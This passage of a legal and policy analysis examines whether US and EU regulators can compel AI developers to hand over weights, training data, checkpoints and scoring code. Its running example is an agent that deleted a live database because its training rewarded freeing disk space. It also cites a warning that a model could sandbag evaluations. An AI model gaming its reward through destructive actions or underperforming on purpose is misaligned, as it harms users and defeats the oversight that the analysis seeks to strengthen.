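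The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, call for the state to set baseline standards, expand incident reporting and gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would also undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Newsom had already signed two bills that could help supply the inspectors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Verification during training could give outsiders access to environments and checkpoints before a failure, but only if the recommendations become binding rules that specify what verifiers may see.

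### Federal attempts to displace state laws

In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's spending package, Government Technology reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

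An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To override SB 53 or the RAISE Act, the federal government would need an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no such act, and no court appears to have blocked either law. The three main bills on frontier AI before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

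The offices in both states may accept a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer could then comply by following that standard. New York would still require a copy of each federal report. MultiState (2025) suggested that coordination between the two states could strengthen their laws against federal challenges. Coordination probably helps more in politics than in court. The two laws are nearly identical, which weakens opponents' complaint about a patchwork of conflicting state rules, but both could still conflict with a federal law.

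### Whether to start with reporting

The case for starting with incident reports is partly practical, because a four-part report takes a developer very little effort and the state does not need a laboratory or secure storage for model weights. Politicians will also accept incident reporting. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later, and Hochul accepted the RAISE Act once the legislature had agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

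Supporters also expect reports to build a record for later laws. California's legislature described timely reports in SB 53 as a way for the government to monitor and respond to dangerous new abilities. The state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, and New York's office can propose changes in its annual report.

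A record limited to deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses will omit most of the failures regulators could learn from. California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face hack, which was a serious warning but injured nobody. Pho reported that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the choice of the narrower law a mistake. The published totals will also be anonymous, so outside researchers could not link a failure to a particular model or training method from them.

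Lowering the threshold would require developers to report more incidents. If every unauthorized break-in counted, the state would have learned of the one at Hugging Face within 15 days. But a short statement from OpenAI would not have shown why its agents kept going. To find the cause, the state would need the law to require developers, after reporting an incident, to preserve the model, its checkpoints and its environments, and to let an independent investigator test them.

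## US constitutional limits on compelling disclosure of weights, code and data

Developers would probably go to court to challenge a law that made them hand over a model and its training environments after an incident. They could raise many of the same objections to an FTC demand today. Their arguments would rest on three constitutional amendments. The Fourth bans unreasonable searches and seizures. The Fifth protects people from having to incriminate themselves and requires the government to pay for property it takes. The First protects freedom of speech.

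Suppose the FTC is investigating the deleted database and demands the agent's final weights, two earlier checkpoints and the scoring code for its clean-up tasks. It promises to keep them confidential and use them only in this investigation. No court appears to have ruled on such a demand, and the closest precedents concern salt producers, hotels, pesticides and cigarettes.

### Searches and subpoenas

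Police normally need a warrant and probable cause to search an office, but an agency that asks for records in writing faces a much easier test. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a newspaper publisher refused to give federal labor officials its records on wages and hours. The Supreme Court held that the officials could obtain the records without probable cause to think the publisher had broken the law, as long as Congress had authorized the inquiry, the records were relevant, and the request was not too vague or sweeping.

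The Court applied the same approach to the FTC in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), when it upheld an order requiring salt producers to report on whether they were obeying an earlier decree. A demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court would uphold such a demand even if it came from nothing more than "official curiosity".

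Suppose an AI agent deletes databases, and the FTC, investigating whether the developer made misleading claims about the agent's safety, demands the weights of three named copies of the model. A court would probably enforce the demand, because the FTC may investigate such claims, the request is definite, and experts could use the weights to rerun the incident. A demand for every checkpoint and the whole pretraining dataset would be easier to challenge, because most of that material would have nothing to do with the deletions. A judge could narrow it, or require the FTC's experts to work on the developer's premises to reduce the risk of theft.

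The developer must also have a chance to object before it is punished. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down an ordinance that required hoteliers to show police their guest registers on the spot or face up to six months in jail. It did so because hotels had no opportunity to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The FTC's civil investigative demands avoid this problem because the agency has to ask a court to enforce them. A law that fined a developer for refusing an on-the-spot inspection would be vulnerable unless the developer could go to a judge first.

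Governments have more freedom to inspect "closely regulated" industries without a warrant. In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because they posed no clear and significant risk to public welfare. AI developers could point out that they have no comparable history of regulation. The government could argue that the most capable models are at least as dangerous as junkyards, and a licensing law such as the one Wills proposes would weaken the developers' argument.

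Logs raise a separate privacy question. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Chatbot users could argue that their conversations deserve similar protection. That argument would not protect the developer's weights, and the retailer in the database case would presumably be willing to let the FTC read its logs.

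### Self-incrimination

An incorporated developer cannot refuse a regulator's demand for its weights on the ground that they might incriminate it, because the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. The Court reasoned that the state creates a corporation and grants it special privileges, and so keeps the right to check whether the corporation has abused them.

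Employees cannot withhold the company's records to protect themselves either. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an engineer with access to the checkpoints would have to produce them on the company's behalf, even if they incriminated the engineer. Prosecutors could use the checkpoints as evidence but could not tell a jury that this particular engineer had handed them over.

The engineer could, however, refuse to testify about whether they knew that the agent scored points for deleting live data, if the answer might expose them to prosecution. The privilege could therefore limit what the FTC learns from the testimony of the AI executives it summoned in October 2026, but not what it learns from their companies' files.

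### Trade secrets as property

Weights are expensive to produce, and much of their value depends on secrecy because a rival with a copy could run the model without paying to train it. A developer forced to disclose them could therefore argue that the government has taken its property and owes it compensation.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Federal law required pesticide makers to submit health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which could use one company's data to assess a competitor's product and publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. The law in force when Monsanto submitted its data determined whether the EPA had taken the company's property.

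| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Result if the EPA used or disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No taking |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy for data the company marked as trade secrets | A taking, if the EPA broke the promise |
| After September 30, 1978 | Advance notice that the EPA could use and disclose data | No taking |

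Notice mattered because a company cannot reasonably rely on secrecy when the law already allows disclosure. If officials promise secrecy and then break that promise, a company that relied on it has a strong claim. Even with such a claim, Monsanto could not stop the disclosure and had to seek compensation afterward.

A court would be unlikely to find that the FTC's demand was a taking, because the developer would keep its model, go on selling it and lose no secrets to competitors. The developer's claim would be much stronger if officials later published the weights or gave them to a government laboratory to build its own agents. Compensation for a leading model could then run into billions of dollars, so the government benefits nearly as much as the developer from promising to limit how it uses the weights.

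Advance warning that data may be published does not always protect the government. Massachusetts required cigarette makers to report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and allowed officials to publish the lists if that might reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck the law down. The lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* because the company in that case had received a valuable government registration in return for its data, and permission to keep selling a legal product in Massachusetts was not a comparable benefit. The cigarette makers' main complaint was that the state could publish their recipes, so the case is much less useful to a developer whose weights would stay confidential.

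A later case, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), reached the opposite result. Oregon requires drug companies to report to a state agency when they raise the price of certain drugs by at least 10 percent in a year. The agency publishes the reports but must withhold trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. When the industry challenged the law, two of the judges, Koh and Bea, disagreed about free speech but both rejected the takings claim. By December 2023, companies had reportedly marked more than 10,500 items as trade secrets, and Oregon had not published any of them.

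The court weighed three factors from *Penn Central* (1978): the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) objects to how the judges treated expectations, arguing that any company in a "highly regulated" industry now risks having to reveal secrets such as training data or Coca-Cola's formula. AI developers are still less heavily regulated than drug makers, which helps them, but this advantage should shrink as disclosure laws accumulate. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, argues that legislators can set the industry's expectations now, before companies can claim to have relied on the absence of disclosure rules.

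Developers might make a different takings argument against government evaluators stationed permanently in their offices. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the Court also said that the government can generally make inspections a condition of a permit. A licensing law that required resident evaluators would therefore be easier to defend than a law that simply ordered developers to let them in.

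### Whether code and weights are speech

Courts first considered whether code is speech when the government restricted the export of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the program's source code was speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

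*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) limited that protection. A magazine had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld the ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

The scoring code for the clean-up tasks resembles the code in these cases, since people wrote it and other people can read it. Weights are a harder case because a computer adjusts them automatically and nobody can read an idea in them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has argued in Lawfare that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. A developer could answer that the weights embody its staff's choices about what the model should say. It could also cite the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson, who have argued that the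 First Amendment usually protects what AI models write, partly because users have a right to read it. But in 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruling in a lawsuit over a teenager's death was not yet prepared to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as speech.

The FTC would not need to win this argument. Bernstein, Junger and the magazine wanted to publish code that the government wanted to suppress. An investigator who asks for a copy of an existing file does not stop the developer from publishing it or make the developer express anything new. Companies routinely hand over emails in investigations, even though emails are plainly speech.

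An order to create something new would be more open to a First Amendment challenge than an order to hand over existing material. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that the government was compelling it to speak. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before the courts settled the point. Running an existing model on a list of prompts would require much less of a developer than the order required of Apple, but an order to retrain a model would invite the same defense.

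### Reports for the public and reports for regulators

The First Amendment is a greater obstacle when a law makes companies write something new. Courts apply one of three tests, which *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes in detail. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

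The test that is easiest for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require a lawyer to warn clients in his advertisement that they might owe court costs if they lost. The required disclosure must be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. The Court tightened this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it rejected a California rule requiring centers opposed to abortion to tell women about state services that included abortion. The Court reasoned that abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

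Lower courts have since treated less political subjects as controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold cite cases in which courts rejected cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A required warning that an AI model might cause a catastrophe could meet the same objection.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated hate speech, misinformation and other disputed content. The state planned to publish those reports. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided the same year, the same court blocked a requirement that companies assess the risks their online services posed to children. Companies would have had to give these assessments to the attorney general on request, but the assessments were exempt from public disclosure. The court blocked the requirement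 despite this confidentiality because companies would still have had to form and write down opinions about which content was harmful.

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court also struck down a confidential filing requirement. California had required charities to give its attorney general the names of their major donors, whether or not he was investigating them, and the Court found that this burdened donors' freedom of association. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, but the state had almost never used the donor lists to start an investigation. It had also accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential forms online. The Court suggested that the state could have sent subpoenas to the charities it suspected.

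A model's weights do not reveal who supports a political cause, so a developer could not use the charities' argument unchanged. But under the decision, a demand to one developer after one incident is still easier to defend than a rule that every developer must deposit its models with the state.

In the Oregon drug case, Judge Koh, writing for the majority, treated the whole report as commercial speech and upheld the reporting requirement under intermediate scrutiny. Judge Bea dissented in part because Oregon also made companies explain why they had raised prices, but he accepted the duties to report prices, revenue and how long a drug had been on sale. Under his distinction between facts and explanations, a rule requiring every developer to explain why its agents misbehave would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a demand for the scoring code, which is also better evidence.

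The Supreme Court may review this decision. The drug industry has petitioned the Court to decide whether intermediate scrutiny is enough and whether companies in highly regulated industries lose their claim to trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*). On June 22, 2026, the Court asked the federal government for its views, which it does in only about a dozen cases a term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*).

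### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, is the main test of these arguments for AI. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train any generative AI system offered to Californians, including systems released since 2022. The summary covers 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic data.

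These summaries would do little to help investigate the deleted database. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. A retailer might learn that the agent's developer had used synthetic data, but not that the data included thousands of clean-up tasks or how the tasks were scored.

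xAI sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law compelled it to speak, took its trade secrets and was too vague. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. In the passages reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained a model on medical data. He rejected xAI's claim that California was trying to influence what Grok says, since nothing in the statute regulates a model's output.

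Bernal ruled for the state, but cautiously. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the easier *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim, if evidence showed that the summaries did little for consumers or that the state required more disclosure than necessary.

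The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Popular AI reported that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the Ninth Circuit rules.

xAI wants strict scrutiny. In its Supreme Court brief in the drug case, it argued that commercial speech covers little more than advertising, so a company that has chosen to say nothing is not engaged in it. Otherwise, it warned, a state could make Rolex explain its prices or Goldman Sachs report how many hours its junior bankers work, because consumers would like to know. This is a fair criticism of a standard that depends on consumers' interest. It has less force against AB 2013's short list of facts about a product.

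The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports California and argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some experts fear a broad victory for xAI could also undermine the public disclosures required by SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at one of the groups supporting California, still expects the courts to lean toward the state.

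xAI's takings claim looks weaker. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic have published training data summaries without obvious damage. xAI would therefore have to show why its own summary would reveal more. Its best argument is that AB 2013 also covers models released before the law existed, when developers had less warning. Hattingh adds that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest with less harm to the company. That point helps xAI challenge a public disclosure law, but it also supports a confidential demand from the FTC.

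Even a broad ruling against AB 2013 would not necessarily protect weights from investigators, because *Morton Salt* and the many subpoena cases that followed it would still be good law.

### Demands that punish speech

An otherwise lawful demand can violate the First Amendment if officials send it to punish the recipient's speech. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, had reported that advertisements on X appeared beside antisemitic posts. In 2025 the FTC sent it a civil investigative demand that included "all data sets and code" needed to replicate its studies of advertising, according to a D.C. Circuit order (2025).

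A federal judge found that the demand was probably retaliation and barred the FTC from enforcing it. In October 2025, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend her order, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, after settling related claims against advertisers, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). The judge objected to the FTC's motive, so the case offers no special protection for datasets and code. The case is also unusual; the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the charity that won the 2021 donor case, called it "almost unheard of" for a federal court to block an agency's demand before the agency has tried to enforce it.

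Anthropic could try a similar argument against the FTC's demand of October 2026, since it publicly defied the Pentagon earlier that year. The argument looks weak on the public record, because OpenAI received a demand on the same day and security incidents at both companies gave the FTC an obvious reason to investigate.

State demands became easier to challenge in April 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a religious nonprofit that runs pregnancy centers, for information about its donors. In *First Choice v. Davenport* (formerly *First Choice v. Platkin*), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the group could sue in federal court without waiting for a state court to order it to comply, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) wrote in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the subpoena had already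 harmed the group by discouraging donors.

The Court decided only that First Choice could bring its case, not that the subpoena was unlawful. A nonprofit such as METR could use the ruling if a state demanded its donors' names, but OpenAI would have difficulty showing that a request for checkpoints deters anyone's political supporters.

### The safest and most exposed demands

A demand for weights is constitutionally safest when it follows a specific incident, specifies the versions, environments and logs that investigators need, and covers existing files. The developer should be able to go to a judge before it owes any penalty. A statute should expressly authorize the demand, keep the material secret, limit its use to the investigation, and require officials to return or destroy their copies afterward. Congress could write such a power without testing the limits of any of these cases.

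A rule requiring every developer to publish its weights would be the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge, especially if it covered models trained before the rule existed. Publication would destroy the weights' value as trade secrets and could require the government to compensate developers. If the rule also required developers to publish opinions about contested harms, it would face strict scrutiny.

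A duty to deposit every new frontier model with an agency falls between these extremes. The government could defend it more easily if the agency kept the weights secret and developers received advance notice and a license in return. But the agency would have to explain why it needed every frontier developer's weights before anything had gone wrong, and it would have to protect them better than California protected the donor lists it collected from charities.

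## Whether the EU AI Act reaches model weights and raw training data

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models and fine developers that refuse. A developer could fight a similar power in an American court. The Commission's rules name model weights but not training data, checkpoints or reinforcement-learning environments, so the Commission would have to argue for access to each of those.

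The power comes from the AI Act, which has separate rules for models and systems. A system is the product a customer uses, such as a chatbot or an agent, and the model is the trained component inside it. The European Commission advises that both sets of rules apply to AI agents. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are located. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but how this affects unreleased models is disputed.

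### From documentation to recall

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give usage information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free open-source models without systemic risk need only the policy and the summary, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026).

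Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to include the training methods, "what the model is designed to optimise for", and the type, origin and amount of the data. In the case of the deleted database, the developer would therefore have to describe what it had trained the model to achieve. It might write "successful completion of administrative tasks" and leave out that the agent scored points for freeing disk space.

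The public summary is less detailed. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found only five summaries published by developers by January 12, 2026. The summaries are meant mainly to help people enforce their copyright and data-protection rights, so even a good one might not explain why an agent deletes things.

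Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it of these models, evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them from attackers and report serious incidents. An incident can count as serious if it causes serious harm to property. The Act sets no minimum loss, so the retailer has a better argument for a report than under California's law, although the developer would first judge whether the incident is serious.

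*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office request the documents required by Articles 53 and 55, "or any additional information" necessary to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act. In its request, the Office must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, specify the information it wants, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two conditions, and either is enough:

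- The information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess the developer's compliance.
- The AI Office wants to investigate an EU-wide systemic risk from a model in the systemic-risk class, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

The AI Office can therefore evaluate a model with systemic risk without first questioning its developer, but it must question the developer of a less capable model before evaluating that model.

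Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If the developer offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 percent of that turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets the same maximum for every violation, including a failure to provide access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for refusing information or access, but that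 appears to be a mistake. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

For models already on the market before August 2, 2025, full enforcement starts later, in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

### What access to a model includes

Article 92 refers only briefly to access through APIs, the interfaces through which programs send queries to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission set out the details in July 2026 in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

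Article 2 of the regulation lets the Commission demand access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. In the database case, access to the infrastructure could help experts check that the developer gave them the same version it gave the retailer.

The Commission can also ask "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation does not define "system state", but the term could cover both the model's internal computations and the software around it. For example, an expert could pause an agent just before it deletes a database, change the database's label from "live" to "test", and see whether the agent behaves differently.

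Under the regulation, access may also include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees". The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, because a test that needs a thousand runs would take 100 days if the developer allowed only ten a day.

Finally, the Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that could record what the officials do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could watch the tests would know what the officials suspected and might change the model or prepare its defense.

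The Commission had published a draft in March and received objections from both industry and safety advocates. The table shows the main changes.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final regulation, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of access | A list of possible kinds of access | A similar list, but access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Staff-level access | "All levels of access granted to employees" | May include all these levels and is not limited to them |
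| Logging | Developer may have to "disable and remove" it | Developer may have to disable it |
| Outside experts | No duty to declare interests and no formal way for developers to object | Experts must declare interests, and developers can submit objections |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, had asked the Commission to remove weights and staff-level access from the list (BSA, 2026). It argued that developers must guard weights closely because governments and criminals want to steal them, and that less trustworthy governments would copy the EU's demand. BSA also pointed out that the code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, lets them offer outside evaluators API access, on-site testing or secure hardware instead of the weights.

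The security argument is a good reason not to send copies of the weights to several outside experts, but a much weaker reason not to let them use the weights on the developer's own servers. BSA's preferred "secure execution environments" could allow that kind of access.

Uuk (2026) supported access to weights in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He cited METR's 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3, where METR warned that its method was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have deliberately done badly without METR noticing. The example shows that relying on queries alone can give misleading results, but not that METR needed the weights, since Uuk emphasizes access to the model's internal reasoning.

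Uuk also wanted the regulation to mention model versions without safeguards. The final text does not, but the Commission could probably obtain them as a form of staff-level access.

Both trade groups objected to the logging clause. CCIA Europe (2026), another technology trade association, argued that a developer without access logs could not meet its Article 55 duty to keep the model secure. If someone stole the weights during an evaluation, the missing logs would also make the theft harder to trace. BSA proposed a logging method that both sides would agree on. For example, an independent custodian could keep sealed logs and open them only after a suspected theft. The final wording permits such an arrangement because it lets the Commission switch off logging only as far as necessary.

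### Whether the regulation goes further than the Act

An implementing regulation can fill in the details of an EU law but cannot add new powers to it. BSA and CCIA Europe both argued that the March draft added new powers, and a developer could repeat their arguments in court. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act.

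The Commission should have little trouble justifying a request for weights. Article 92 gives it access to "the general-purpose AI model", and the weights are the central part of that model. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" also shows that lawmakers expected the Commission to need more than an API.

The power to modify a system is easier to challenge. BSA argued that Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, not intervene in it. This objection would be serious if officials changed the agent while customers were using it, but weaker if they changed a separate copy on a test server, since that would only be an experiment. The logging clause has even less support in the Act, which does not mention developers monitoring an evaluation. The Commission would have to defend the clause as necessary for a reliable test.

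The Commission's power to impose interim measures looks the most vulnerable to legal challenge. It can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the matter is urgent and there appears to be a violation. CCIA Europe objected that the Act provides for such measures against AI systems but not against models, and that developers would have no right to be heard first. The Commission can answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. But the Act authorized the Commission to write rules on how to conduct evaluations and fining proceedings, not rules that let it impose temporary bans.

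### Training data, checkpoints and environments

The Commission can argue for access to training artifacts mainly by calling them "additional information" under Article 91 or by treating them as part of staff access to a model under Article 92.

Article 91 is probably the better basis for demanding training data. A dataset is information, and the AI Office may need to see some of it to check whether the developer's summary is accurate. If the developer claimed there that it had used no customer data, for instance, officials could ask to search the dataset for server logs. The developer would cite Article 78, as CCIA Europe does, because it limits the AI Office to data strictly necessary for its work. A court might then allow samples or a supervised search but refuse a demand for trillions of words.

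The AI Office could more easily justify a request for the scoring code for the clean-up tasks. Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to assess and reduce the model's risks, and a reward for deleting files is relevant to whether the developer met that duty. The code is also short compared with a pretraining dataset. The AI Office would still have to explain why a description of the code was not enough, perhaps because the description conflicted with the agent's behavior.

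Under Article 92, the Commission could argue that staff-level access should include checkpoints, datasets and environments because the developer's researchers use them every day. But that article covers access to the model, and the regulation refers to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned". A developer could answer that a dataset is used to make the model and is not an element of the finished one. This answer is less convincing for a checkpoint, which is an earlier version of the same weights. For the scoring code, it is stronger than for a checkpoint but weaker than for a dataset. Both texts mention source code without limiting it to the code that runs the model, but a developer could argue that the limit is implied.

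For high-risk AI systems, Article 74 of the Act gives authorities "full access" to the "training, validation and testing data sets". A developer could argue that lawmakers would have used the same words in Article 92 if they had wanted the Commission to have the same access. The open-ended wording of Article 92 counts against this argument, but it is a weak basis for demanding a complete pretraining dataset. The Commission seems to have a better chance of obtaining a few checkpoints and the code for one environment.

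It is also uncertain whether access includes taking a copy, because neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions copies. The Commission sets the "technical means" and "conditions" of access, so it could order a developer to install the weights on a secure Commission server. The developer would probably propose using its own server and argue that this was enough for the evaluation. Article 91 requires the developer to "supply" information, which normally means handing it over, but using that wording to obtain the weights would bypass Article 92's conditions for an evaluation.

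The AI Act does not give the Commission power to enter or search a model developer's offices or data centers. Officials could access the hosting infrastructure over a network, but if the developer refused, they would have to fine it or restrict its model.

### Stronger powers over AI systems

The Commission's powers over AI systems fill several of these gaps. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, added most of these powers in July 2026. While EU governments were still negotiating the inspection powers, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared them to those in competition law.

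Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone enforces the Act for most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. It therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI models inside it. It also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some systems, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

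The new powers in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* let officials enter a company's premises in the EU, examine data on any medium, take copies, question staff and seal records during an inspection. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check whether the inspection would be arbitrary or excessive but not whether the investigation is necessary. If the company resists, national authorities must help the officials, with the police if appropriate.

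The AI Office can also order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. It can request information either informally or by binding decision. A company may decline an informal request, but if it answers, it must not mislead.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Named in the implementing regulation | Not named, though "data" and access to the system could cover them |
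| Training datasets | Not named | Full access for high-risk systems |
| Source code | Named | Available for high-risk systems on two conditions |
| Entry to premises | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Taking copies | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Retention order | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Maximum fine for refusal | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | The same |
| Daily penalty | Mentioned, but with no amount or procedure | Up to 5 percent of average daily turnover |

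Daily penalties matter because a developer might prefer one fine to months of scrutiny. Uuk pointed out in April that the Act mentions periodic penalties for model developers without setting grounds, a procedure or a maximum, and the final implementing regulation did not fix this. For AI systems, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments* provides all three. A developer with annual turnover of €20 billion has an average daily turnover of about €55 million, so its daily penalty could reach €2.7 million. After about 220 days, the penalties would exceed the maximum single fine of €600 million.

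The explicit right to see training data applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Authorities can get the full training, validation and testing datasets for these systems when their work requires it, including through remote access, according to the text from the law firm Hannes Snellman. They can see source code only if they show that they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that tests and checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

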